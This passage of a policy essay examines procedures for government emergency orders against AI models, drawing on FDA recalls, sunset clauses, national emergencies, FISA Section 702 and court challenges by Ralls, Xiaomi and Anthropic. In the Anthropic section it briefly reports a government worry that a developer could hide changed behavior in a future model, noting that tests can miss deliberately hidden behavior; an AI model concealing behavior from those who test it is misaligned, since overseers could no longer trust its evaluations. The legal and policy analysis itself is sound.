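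The FDA's evidence was stronger than Raw Farm admitted. In July the agency confirmed the company's cheese and milk as the source, based on interviews, supply records and laboratory data. But some evidence favored the company. According to the FDA's *Outbreak Investigation of E. coli O157:H7* (2026), the agency tested 19 cheese samples and found *E. coli* in only one. It was a different strain, and the cheese had never reached stores. The last known illness began on February 20, before the FDA's first public request, so the delay may not have made anyone ill.

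In other cases, restraint has harmed people. Food Safety News' *FDA chasing after voluntary recalls but doesn't often take mandatory route* (2018) describes an Inspector General's report that found that the FDA could not always ensure prompt food recalls, and that some consumers had become ill as a result.

Both explanations seem right, at different stages. The FDA seldom sends a formal invitation because it then has to follow a demanding procedure, and most companies yield once they get one. None of the three food cases led to a hearing, because Kasel and USPlabs recalled their products first and Triangle missed its chance to have one. The small number of orders is good evidence that the FDA doesn't issue them casually, but we can't infer much from it about whether each threat was justified.

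### Staged orders for AI models

A procedure like the one for food would have left a written record of any request to fix Fable 5. Commerce could have sent Anthropic a notice on Friday, June 12, describing the jailbreak and giving it 24 hours to repair the flaw or disable the affected capability. If Anthropic had refused, Commerce could have issued a stop order on Saturday and would have had to offer a hearing by Monday. A developer can change a hosted model faster than a dairy can recall its cheese, so the notice period could be shorter in an urgent case.

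The law should count these notices even when the developer complies, so that Congress learns of cases like the limited launch of GPT-5.6, in which a request was enough. The rule would have to cover informal requests too. The FDA counts public warnings in its annual report only after it has sent a formal invitation, so the report could omit its repeated public requests to Raw Farm.

Requiring a senior official to make the decision would probably have made no difference in June, because Lutnick, a Cabinet member, signed the letter himself. Such a rule mainly limits the number of orders, since a Secretary has time to study only a few. It is more useful if the official must also publish reasons. Califano's order set out the evidence, acknowledged conflicting testimony and explained why better labels would not work quickly enough. Requiring Lutnick to address the same five criteria would have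 made him consider the network defenders who would lose access and whether a narrower measure would be enough.

Comparable laboratory evidence would be much harder to get for an AI model. Any competent laboratory can test a bottle of kratom for salmonella, and experts agree on what a positive result means. Whether a jailbreak makes a model dangerous depends on who tries it, how long they spend, and what they could do with other tools. Officials and developers would need to agree on tests and thresholds before an emergency. The OxyElite Pro case may offer a better guide once people have been harmed. Investigators could compare the times of attacks with the developer's account records, much as the FDA compared illnesses with what patients had taken.

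An AI model also has no equivalent of a batch. A food company can recall one flavor or one week's production and keep selling the rest, but all the customers of a hosted model use the same weights. An order could instead cover only one version, capability or group of users. The closest parallel is a medical device that runs on software. GAO counts corrections as recalls, and notes that an insulin pump recall might involve only a software change. An AI law could likewise define a recall to include a repair, which would give officials an option between a full shutdown and no action.

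A hearing within two days is more useful if the person conducting it is independent. The FDA at least has decades of experience with contaminated food and scientists who did not work on the original investigation. The Commerce Department has much less experience with dangerous AI models. Congress could keep the FDA's timetable but assign the hearing to an officer outside the department that issued the order.

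## Sunset clauses and the renewal of emergency powers

An emergency wiretap approval lapses after seven days unless a judge issues an order, and a restraining order issued without notice expires within 14 days unless a judge extends it. These limits apply to individual orders, but the government can keep using the same power indefinitely. A sunset clause ends the power itself on a set date unless the legislature votes to keep it.

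### One order or the whole power

Expiry protects the party bound by an order, because officials have to show again that the danger exists or let the order lapse. It does little to stop officials from routinely issuing weak orders. An official could issue a 14-day order against a different model every two weeks for a year, and nobody would have to review all 26 together.

A sunset clause gives legislators a reason to review every order issued under an emergency power, including those that no developer challenged. But this review comes too late to help any one developer. If Congress created a shutdown power for three years and officials misused it in the first month, the affected developer would wait almost three years for the renewal vote, which wouldn't bring back lost customers.

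Emergency powers and the orders issued under them both need expiry dates. Sunset clauses often preserve orders that officials issued before the power expired, so that an ongoing wiretap, for example, isn't cut off. An order with no expiry date of its own can then remain in force after the power used to issue it has ended.

The Export Control Reform Act, which Commerce used against Anthropic, has no sunset clause. An earlier export law did, but its deadlines achieved little because presidents declared national emergencies to keep the export regulations in effect when the law lapsed. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists six declarations between 1983 and 2001 titled "Continuation of Export Control Regulations". The last of them was still in force this June.

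### Emergencies that presidents renew

In the 1970s a Senate committee discovered that four outdated national emergencies were still in effect, as Little recounts for History.com. One was Franklin Roosevelt's bank emergency of 1933. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended all four and set each new declaration to expire after one year. A declaration gives the president access to powers in more than 130 statutory provisions, on matters such as bank accounts and communications networks.

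The president can renew an emergency without Congress's agreement by publishing a notice in the 90 days before its anniversary. President Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran on November 14, 1979, ten days after militants seized the US embassy in Tehran. That emergency is now 47 years old. The Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2025) says it was renewed because relations with Iran had "not yet normalized" and the two countries were still carrying out agreements from January 1981.

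The Brennan Center's list includes 33 emergencies declared between November 1979 and September 14, 2001. Presidents revoked or terminated 22 of them and were still renewing nine in June 2026. Only one ended because a president let the renewal deadline pass. That emergency protected Russian uranium payments from seizure, and a new one with the same practical effect had already replaced it. Another, declared over Iran in 1980, seems never to have been renewed or ended. One other emergency technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice was late, but the president renewed it anyway.

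Presidents do end emergencies, but hardly any have expired simply because the deadline passed. New declarations have also become more frequent. Presidents declared about seven per four-year term between 1981 and January 2025, according to a *New York Times* analysis (beSpacific, *How Trump Used 10 Emergency Declarations to Justify Hundreds of Actions*). Donald Trump declared at least nine in 2025 alone (The Preamble, *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*). On November 5, 2026, 51 emergencies were active (EconoTimes, *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers*, 2026).

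The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let the House and Senate end an emergency with a resolution that the president could not block, an arrangement called a legislative veto. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration case, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot change people's legal rights without sending the president a measure to sign or veto. Congress rewrote the emergencies act in 1985 to comply, so ending an emergency against the president's wishes now takes two-thirds of both houses. In 2019 both houses voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the House fell short of the two-thirds needed to override him.

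Two current proposals would reverse this. Legal scholars Ilya Somin and Joshua Braver would let a declaration last 10 to 14 days, depending on whether Congress is in session, and the Brennan Center would allow 30 days. After that, the emergency would end unless a majority in Congress voted to continue it, whereas today opponents need a supermajority to stop one.

### A sanctions law becomes a tariff law

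Annual renewal also does not stop a president from using an old power in a new way. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) applies once a president declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Presidents had used it mainly for sanctions, but in 2025 Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits and used the act to impose tariffs, including 25 percent on most Canadian and Mexican goods and at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners. The total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent.

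On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, by six votes to three, that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorize tariffs. No president before Trump had used the act to impose them. The government had relied on the president's power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. The majority answered that a tariff is a tax, and that the government could not name any statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax.

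Three of the six justices also relied on the major questions doctrine and saw no exception for emergency statutes. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough. The six votes therefore overstate the Court's support for Legion LegalTech's use of that doctrine against the Fable 5 order.

The lawsuit by five small businesses took ten months, from April 2025 to February 2026. They won in both lower courts, but the appeals court let the tariffs stay in force while the case continued, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Supreme Court Vacates IEEPA Tariffs*. Estimates of the money collected range from over $130 billion, in the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, to over $200 billion, in the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Media Roundup*. The justices gave no guidance on refunds. Within hours of the ruling, the administration imposed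 replacement tariffs under a 1974 trade law that limits them to 150 days unless Congress extends them.

The yearly deadline played no part in this, because Trump had declared the trade-deficit emergency in April 2025 and the Court ruled before its first renewal was due. Congress did not provide a quick check either. The emergencies act gives resolutions to end an emergency a fast route to a vote, but in 2025 House leaders blocked that route by adopting rules under which days of the session did not count toward the act's deadlines for a vote.

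The Court also did not address what counts as an emergency, including whether trade deficits that had lasted for decades were an unusual threat. The Cato Institute's *IEEPA tariffs and Supreme Court* describes a hypothetical later president banning imports of gasoline-powered cars as a climate emergency, and suggests that a ruling for Trump would have shown how to do it. Yet IEEPA expressly mentions prohibiting imports, so such a ban might still be easier to defend than a tariff. In *One Emergency After Another*, Diamond (2026) quotes Justice Robert Jackson, the dissenter in the Nutrilite case, who warned in 1952 that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies".

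### Surveillance powers with end dates

Deadlines have had more effect on surveillance laws, because Congress has to pass each renewal. About six weeks after the September 11 attacks, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to end on December 31, 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006 and gave the other two a new end date. One of those two allowed roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect from phone to phone, and the other, section 215, let the FBI obtain business records. A 2004 power to monitor foreign terrorism suspects with no known ties to a group had the same end date.

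Congress renewed all three in 2010 and 2011. By then the government was using section 215 to collect records of millions of Americans' phone calls in bulk, which the public learned only when Edward Snowden leaked a court order in June 2013. The next deadline, June 1, 2015, gave opponents of the program some leverage. The powers lapsed for a day before the USA FREEDOM Act restored them, banned the bulk collection and created a role for outside lawyers, who now sometimes argue in the FISA court. This is probably the best American example of a sunset clause forcing a real change, although the change also depended on the leak.

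The three powers lapsed again on March 15, 2020, and an attempt to revive them that spring failed after Trump threatened a veto. Investigators could still use them in any investigation that had begun before the lapse, however long it went on. For new cases, the business-records power returned to its narrower pre-2001 form.

Section 702 of FISA, the power to monitor foreigners abroad, has had an end date since Congress created it in 2008:

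| Deadline | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2012 | Renewed it for five years |
| December 31, 2017 | Extended it for less than three weeks, then to the end of 2023 |
| December 31, 2023 | Extended it to April 2024 in the annual defense bill |
| April 19, 2024 | Renewed it for two years, with new limits on FBI searches |
| April 20, 2026 | Extended it for 10 days |
| April 30, 2026 | Extended it to June 12 |
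| June 12, 2026 | Let it lapse |

In March 2026 Trump asked Congress to extend the surveillance law for another 18 months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Leaves Contentious Spy Law on the Brink of Expiration* (2026). The House considered a five-year extension and then the 18-month one, which about 20 Republicans and most Democrats blocked. Shortly after 2 a.m., the House approved a 10-day extension by voice vote, according to PBS's *Senate extends controversial surveillance program used by U.S. spy agencies*. On April 29 the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191, but the next day Congress could agree only on a six-week extension.

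Trump then hardened the opposition by choosing Bill Pulte, a loyalist mortgage official, to lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence temporarily. Democratic support for the law collapsed, Sledge reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). A last attempt at a temporary extension failed with opposition from both parties, according to ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). Section 702 lapsed on the same day that Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic.

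The surveillance continued under a one-year approval that the FISA court had reportedly granted in March. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that orders already in effect continue until their own expiry date. The Brennan Center puts that date at March 17, 2027. Until then, phone and internet companies must keep handing over data and remain protected from lawsuits. Some legislators feared that companies would refuse to comply and challenge the orders in court, but the FISA court had enforced an order under a similar rule in 2008, after an earlier surveillance law expired. Once the current approval ends, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target.

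The lapse gave Congress nine months to negotiate without losing the intelligence, but it also made the deadline easier to miss. In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the Justice Department were still asking Congress to restore the power. More than 25 civil society groups objected to adding it to the defense bill at the last stage without a proper debate, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). As of November 18, nobody had settled whether the bill would include it.

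Earlier deadlines may have improved the FBI's behavior. Its searches for Americans' data in the Section 702 collection fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The 2024 renewal can't explain the whole fall, because the internal FBI approval procedures it wrote into law already existed. But an agency that expects a vote on its powers has a good reason to use them less.

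### Do legislators really reconsider?

Britain tried more frequent votes during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Coronavirus Act 2020 gave most of its temporary powers a two-year limit and required a House of Commons vote every six months on whether they should continue. If members voted no, ministers had to end the powers within 21 days.

The Commons voted to continue the temporary powers by 330 to 24 in September 2020, after a 90-minute debate, and by 484 to 76 in March 2021. In October 2021 it agreed without a recorded vote. Members had to accept or reject the powers as a package, so voting against the power to detain infectious people also meant voting against help for hospitals. The Commons renewed the detention power even though prosecutors had reviewed the charges brought under it in the first year and found all of them wrong. The two-year limit was more effective, ending most of the remaining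 powers in March 2022. The votes also did not cover the lockdowns, which ministers in England had imposed mainly under a 1984 public health law.

Research on sunset clauses gives them qualified support. In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), Jacob Gersen draws on legal theory and the history of temporary laws to argue for them when a risk is newly recognized, because legislators know little at first and can correct the law once they know more. Frontier AI fits this description well, but the argument depends on someone gathering the missing information before the vote. In 2011, most of the relevant information about section 215 was secret.

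In a 2013 article in *Public Law*, John Ip used case studies to examine sunset clauses in counter-terrorism laws and found a mixed record. Renewals are common, but legislatures sometimes refuse. In February 2007, Canada's House of Commons voted 159 to 124 to let powers of preventive arrest and compulsory questioning lapse. Parliament restored both powers in 2013.

Frank Fagan and Fırat Bilgel (2015) analyzed bills in the US Congress of 2007 and 2008 and found that those with a sunset clause were more likely to pass. Legislators with doubts may vote for a power because they expect another chance to stop it. If renewal then becomes routine, the sunset clause has helped create a permanent power that might not otherwise have passed. None of this work can establish what a legislature would have done without a deadline, because nobody assigns sunset clauses to laws at random.

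### Rising majorities

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed making emergency powers harder to renew over time, so that a determined minority could stop an emergency that the majority had grown used to. After a major terrorist attack, the president could act alone for a week or two. Congress could then continue the emergency for about two months by a simple majority. The next two months would need 60 percent of the vote, the two after that 70 percent, and every later renewal 80 percent. In a full Senate vote, 41 of the 100 senators could end the emergency at the 60 percent stage, and 21 could end it at the 80 percent stage.

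Several legal scholars objected to Ackerman's plan. David Cole criticized what it allowed in the meantime, including detaining people without evidence against them, and he trusted judges more than Ackerman did. Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge worried that a separate set of rules for emergencies would weaken the ordinary Constitution. Adrian Vermeule argued in 2006 that the plan was self-defeating, because the political pressures Ackerman feared would also keep politicians from adopting it or sticking to it. If the rising majorities were only in a statute, a later Congress could also repeal them by a simple majority.

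South Africa's constitution limits a state of emergency to 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension needs a majority, and later ones need 60 percent. When COVID-19 arrived, the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute. A minister could extend it month by month without a vote, and it lasted two years.

Requiring a larger majority for each renewal also suits terrorism better than AI. Ackerman assumed the danger would fade after an attack, so continuing the emergency would become harder to justify. But AI models are becoming more capable, and the case for a shutdown power may be stronger in its fourth year than in its first. His idea fits a single order better than the power itself. Each extension of an order could require stronger evidence, since officials have had more time to test the model, and a judge could apply that rule without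 asking legislators to vote on a particular company's product.

### A sunset for AI shutdown powers

A sunset measured in months could help keep the law current, but Congress would probably struggle to manage it. Fable 5 came about two months after Mythos Preview, so a list of dangerous capabilities that Congress wrote in January could be out of date by summer. But Congress spent this spring trying to renew Section 702 and managed less than eight weeks of extensions. A six-month deadline would keep it negotiating almost constantly and would probably lead to hurried votes like the 2 a.m. vote on Section 702. Congress would also have little to examine, since the June order is the only one of its kind so far.

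Separate expiry dates for the technical criteria and the power to issue orders would be better. The tests and thresholds that define a dangerous model could expire every six months unless the responsible agency reissued them with new test results. The power to issue orders could last two years, so that each Congress voted once on whether to renew it. An expiry date in the autumn of an odd-numbered year would keep the vote away from congressional elections and the weeks after them, when departing members can still vote.

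Legislators would also need the record well before they vote. A report due 90 days earlier could list every order, every informal request to restrict a model, and every case in which a reviewer found the evidence too weak. Some of the evidence might have to stay secret, but the section 215 renewals are a good reason to make officials disclose the kinds of models and conduct they use the power against.

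Deadlock could still end a power that the public needs. The law can reduce the harm by letting existing orders run until they expire. If the power ends on September 30, 2029, and officials issue a 14-day order on September 28, the model stays offline until October 12, which gives the government two weeks to ask a court for an injunction. After the lapse, officials could no longer act alone against new threats, but they could still seek a temporary restraining order if Congress had given them a clear legal basis to sue. The government would then respond somewhat more slowly, much as it will when Section 702 approvals end and it must return to individual court orders.

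Officials may also look for another law to use. Before Section 702 lapsed, two Senate committee chairs urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. For AI, Commerce could send another "is informed" letter. A sunset clause in a new shutdown law would have little effect unless Congress also barred officials from using export controls to shut down a hosted model for everyone.

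## Court challenges to national-security orders: Ralls, Xiaomi and Anthropic

A developer whose model is offline normally has to sue, because it can't wait for Congress to vote on a sunset clause. In a national-security case, it may have to sue without seeing all the evidence against it.

Court challenges by three companies show how well review works after an order has taken effect. Ralls had bought some planned wind farms, Xiaomi makes phones, and Anthropic supplied AI models to the US military. None of the orders shut down an AI model, but each took effect before the company had seen the government's evidence or had a chance to answer it. The table counts the days from each order.

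| Order | First ruling | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Ralls must stop building (July 25, 2012) | Day 212: trial judge dismisses most of its claims | Day 720: appeals court rules for Ralls; settlement after nearly 1,200 days |
| Xiaomi listed as a military company (January 14, 2021) | Day 57: judge blocks the listing | Day 131: judge cancels the listing with the government's agreement |
| Public directives against Anthropic (February 27, 2026), challenged in California | Day 27: judge blocks them | Day 181: judge rules for Anthropic |
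| Formal designation of Anthropic (March 3, 2026), challenged in Washington, DC | Day 36: appeals court refuses a stay | Day 206: appeals court upholds the designation; Anthropic asks for a rehearing |

The fastest ruling took 27 days. Commerce lifted its June order against Fable 5 after 18.

### Ralls and the unseen evidence

In March 2012, Ralls, a company owned by two executives of the Chinese machinery maker Sany, bought four companies that were developing wind farms in north-central Oregon. The sites were in or near airspace that the Navy used for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. Ralls notified CFIUS only after the purchase.

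On July 25, CFIUS ordered Ralls to stop construction and stay off the sites. On September 28, President Barack Obama ordered the company to sell the sites within 90 days. Neither order explained the danger. Ralls argued that other foreign-made turbines already stood in the area, much as Anthropic later argued that other models could do what Fable 5 did.

The government replied that Ralls had already put its case to CFIUS and had taken a risk by completing the purchase before doing so. It also relied on a statute that bars courts from reviewing the president's decisions on foreign purchases. The trial judge dismissed the case.

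The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reversed that decision on July 15, 2014. No federal court had previously considered how due process applies to CFIUS, according to *Bringing More Due Process to CFIUS* (Wakeman, 2014). Judge Henderson read the ban on review as covering the president's judgment about security but not the procedure he used to reach it (*Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S*, 2014). The court held that Ralls was entitled to notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it, but that the government could keep its classified evidence secret. Ralls's talks with CFIUS had not been enough because nobody had described the concerns it needed to answer.

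After winning the right to see the evidence, Ralls received 3,487 pages on November 21, 2014, according to vLex's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review*. That was 849 days after the first order. The government settled with Ralls in late 2015. Ralls never built the wind farms, but Sany said Ralls could transfer the projects to another buyer.

### Xiaomi and the entrepreneur's award

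On January 14, 2021, six days before President Trump's first term ended, the Defense Department listed Xiaomi as a "Communist Chinese military company." Under an executive order from November 2020, Americans would have to stop buying Xiaomi's shares on March 15 and sell their existing shares within a year.

The department had two main pieces of evidence. Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, had received a Chinese government award for his contribution to the country's economy, and the company was investing heavily in 5G networks and AI, which officials considered essential to modern warfare. Officials also pointed to China's policy of using civilian companies' technology to strengthen its armed forces, which makes it hard to distinguish a phone maker from a military supplier.

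Judge Rudolph Contreras blocked the listing on March 12, three days before the ban on buying shares was due to start. He noted that about 500 entrepreneurs had received the same award, including the head of an infant formula company, and that many consumer electronics makers were also investing in 5G and AI. The law required the company to be owned by, controlled by or affiliated with the Chinese military or certain other bodies. He took "affiliated" to mean effective control or common ownership, and found that the department had shown neither. He also doubted that the matter was urgent, because officials had not used the power for almost 20 years after Congress created it.

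The new administration did not appeal. In May it agreed to drop the listing, and the judge cancelled it on May 25. The change of president may have mattered as much as the ruling, since new officials can abandon a weak case without admitting a mistake of their own. But the March ruling had already given Xiaomi most of what it needed.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began over a contract. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The company's terms barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop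 most of its restrictions but kept those two.

On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of sensitive government contracts. He also raised the possibility of forcing it to comply under the Defense Production Act, an emergency law on essential supplies. Anthropic publicly refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it.

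Formal letters dated March 3 followed. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) describes the designation as the first of its kind against an American company. Hegseth used two statutes. One, 10 U.S.C. 3252, covers the military's national security systems, and Anthropic challenged that designation before a trial judge in San Francisco. The other, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of a 2018 procurement law. Hickey's *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026) explains that a company has 60 days to challenge an exclusion under that law in the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic filed in both courts on March 9.

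The department gave its reasons in a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He called Claude a "black box" and wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter it during a military operation if it thought the military had crossed one of the company's limits. He also wrote that Anthropic had wanted a role in approving operational decisions. He later explained that the company's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that officials would have to call for permission to make an exception to a limit. An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation, and the company had taken its case to the press during private negotiations.

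The government later put more weight on a different danger, that Anthropic could hide a change in a future version of Claude. At a hearing in May, the government's lawyer described a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The concern is serious because tests can miss behavior that a developer has deliberately hidden. An army that relies on a model therefore has to trust the company that trains the next version.

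Anthropic answered that it could not see, change or switch off a model running on the department's systems. A deployed model doesn't change on its own. The department and its cloud providers test each new model, and the department decides when to install it. Anthropic's limits were contract terms that it had no technical means to enforce. The company had passed an 18-month review to gain a top-secret clearance, had confirmed that it did not object to the operation, and had offered to help the department switch suppliers. It argued that the government was punishing it for speaking publicly about the risks of AI.

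### Two courts, two answers

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the directives and the section 3252 designation on March 26. The government appealed but didn't ask for an emergency stay. On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims, including retaliation for protected speech and denial of due process.

Much of her reasoning concerned the order of events. Michael completed his memo on March 2, one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation. On March 4, Michael emailed Anthropic about the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Regulations required the department's intelligence under secretary to provide a risk assessment, but Michael, who was also negotiating the contract, provided it instead. The statute required officials to consider less intrusive measures, but the judge found only a standard sentence saying none were available.

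By the time Judge Lin ruled, the government had also stopped claiming that Anthropic could interfere with a model during an operation. She thought the company could have cleared up that misunderstanding if anyone had asked. The department remained free to buy its AI from someone else, and she found no emergency that justified acting before asking.

The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, refused on April 8 to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. But it agreed to hear the case quickly, and on September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had stayed within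 his authority and was responsible for weighing the risks of new technology. Judge Henderson, who had written the *Ralls* opinion, dissented.

The wording of the statutes may explain part of the difference. Section 3252 concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while Section 4713 refers to "any person". Judge Lin could not reconcile the word "adversary" with a supplier arguing openly about a contract. The two courts also focused on different evidence. Judge Lin treated the angry public statements as proof of the government's motive, whereas Katsas suggested at the May hearing that the court could ignore "all the crazy rhetoric" and still find a genuine worry about an unpredictable model.

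Section 4713 also lets agencies issue urgent orders. An agency normally has to notify the company and let it respond before deciding. If the agency's head finds an urgent national-security interest, the agency can act immediately, but it must then give notice and consider the company's response as soon as practicable. Anthropic (2026) told the court that it did not receive the formal determination until March 19, more than two weeks after the letter. The department did not decide on the company's request for reconsideration until about the start of June, three months after the designation, and it left the designation in place. As in an FDA recall hearing, the agency reviewed its own decision, but here it had no fixed deadline.

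On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, also warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has overturned three major rulings that favored the executive branch since 2018. The request was still pending when he wrote on November 20.

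For now, Anthropic has won in one court but remains shut out of much Pentagon work because it has not won in the other. Contractors can still deal with it on business unrelated to the military. Because the government used two statutes, Anthropic had to win twice. A developer facing a shutdown could have the same problem if several agencies had overlapping powers.

### Evidence the company cannot see

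The outcome of the California case depended on Anthropic being able to read the government's evidence. The government filed its entire record publicly, so the company's engineers could explain why the supposed backdoor did not exist. If Michael's memo had been secret, a judge reading it without their explanation might well have believed it.

Courts have several ways to handle classified evidence. The simplest is for a judge to inspect it privately, which the 2018 procurement law allows. Private inspection protects a company from an order that has no evidence to support it. It's much less useful against a technical mistake, because the judge may have no reason to suspect one.

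The government can also write an unclassified summary that leaves out how it got the information. In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Department of the Treasury* (2012), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case of an Oregon charity whose assets the Treasury had frozen over alleged links to terrorism. The judges said the Treasury should have considered giving the charity a summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see the evidence, but they thought neither would have changed the result, so this part of the ruling did not help the charity.

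A summary could be particularly useful when an order concerns an AI model. Officials could tell the developer that a foreign group had gained access to its model, and roughly when, without identifying the informant. The developer could then search its account records. Anthropic might have learned from such a summary in June whether the reported fear about a China-linked group prompted the Fable 5 order.

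Lawyers with security clearances have represented detainees at Guantánamo Bay. They read the classified evidence in a secure room and cannot discuss it with their clients. This works best when the lawyer can spot weaknesses in the evidence without help. A lawyer who reads that a jailbreak unlocks a dangerous ability needs to ask an engineer with a clearance whether that is plausible. A developer that does classified work may already employ such engineers, but a small one probably doesn't, and getting a clearance can take months.

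A judge can also appoint an expert under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The expert must share any findings with both sides and answer their questions. Some judges have instead used technical advisers, who explain the subject privately without giving evidence, much as outside specialists can help the FISA court. An expert with a clearance could rerun the government's test on the model and on competing models. Choosing a few such people before an emergency would save weeks, since a judge can't easily find someone who has a clearance, understands frontier models and has no ties to a leading developer.

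### How far judges defer

Even when a court sees all the evidence, it may accept the government's prediction of harm. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that banned TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, gave up control. Congress feared that China could use the app's data on about 170 million American users for spying or blackmail. TikTok objected that this fear was speculative. The justices answered that lawmakers often have to act on forecasts, and they gave Congress's forecast "substantial deference". They also ruled that the law could stand even if a narrower measure, such as a data-security agreement, might have worked.

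The Supreme Court decided the TikTok case without relying on classified material that the government had submitted and TikTok's lawyers could not see. Justice Gorsuch welcomed this in a separate opinion, writing that secret evidence raises "obvious constitutional concerns".

An earlier attempt to restrict TikTok failed in September 2020, when Judge Carl Nichols blocked a Commerce Department ban on new downloads hours before it was due to take effect. He thought the ban probably violated the exception for informational materials in the emergency economic powers act. Legion LegalTech later invoked the same exception against the Fable 5 order. The clearest difference in 2025 was that Congress had passed a law about TikTok itself, after its own investigations, and allowed 270 days before the ban. A shutdown order under a new AI statute would probably be harder to overturn than the June order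 was, even on the same evidence. Congress therefore needs to write the limits into the statute instead of expecting judges to add them.

The aftermath is also a reason to be cautious about such forecasts. The TikTok ban took effect on January 19, 2025, and President Trump suspended its enforcement the next day and several more times after that. The app stayed available to Americans for months after the Court accepted that Congress had good reason to restrict it.

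### Does late review deter weak orders?

The Pentagon's lists of Chinese companies suggest that losing in court does not always teach officials to prepare better cases. The government knew from *Ralls* that it had to share unclassified evidence in at least some security cases, and the Defense Department knew from *Xiaomi* that a judge would examine its reasons. Yet *Litigators of the Week* (Todd, 2026) reports that in January 2024 the department put Hesai, a maker of laser sensors for cars, on a successor to the Xiaomi list without warning or a hearing. In August 2026, the D.C. Circuit reversed a ruling for the department. The opinion, by Judge Garcia (2026), held that the department should have given Hesai notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to respond. The court left Hesai on the list while the department corrected the procedure.

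The same month, five years after *Xiaomi*, a judge blocked the listing of WuXi AppTec, a Chinese pharmaceutical services company. Ropes & Gray (2026) reports that he found all three of the department's reasons factually deficient.

This is evidence against strong deterrence, but it can't rule out a weaker effect, because nobody outside the government can count the orders that its lawyers talked officials out of issuing. The department changed its argument in Anthropic's case once it had to defend the first one before a judge, so litigation can at least expose a bad reason for an order.

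Officials have little to lose if a court rules against them late, because they don't pay the company's losses and the government usually doesn't either. By then, the order may already have had its intended effect. Before Judge Lin blocked the directives against Anthropic, more than 100 business customers had contacted the company with concerns, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract had moved its work for the FDA to a rival model. An early injunction is a better deterrent because it takes away what the official hoped to gain. Xiaomi benefited from the 60 days between its listing and the investment ban, but a developer ordered to shut down a model immediately would have no such interval.

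### The companies that never sue

These cases also give a distorted picture of national-security orders, because only companies that can afford to sue appear in them. Paul Clement, a former US solicitor general, argued the appeal for Ralls. Xiaomi was one of the world's largest phone makers. Anthropic told Judge Lin that the government's actions could cost it several billion dollars in 2026, so it had reason to spend heavily on lawyers. Its supporters in the D.C. Circuit included 149 former judges, retired military leaders, and employees of OpenAI and Google. White & Case advises companies that winning such a case takes the right factual record and early preparation, both of which cost money.

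A developer with 20 employees could run out of money before day 27. Federal law lets some small businesses recover their legal fees if they win and the government's position was not substantially justified, but they have to stay in business until then. Most small developers would probably accept whatever conditions officials offered.

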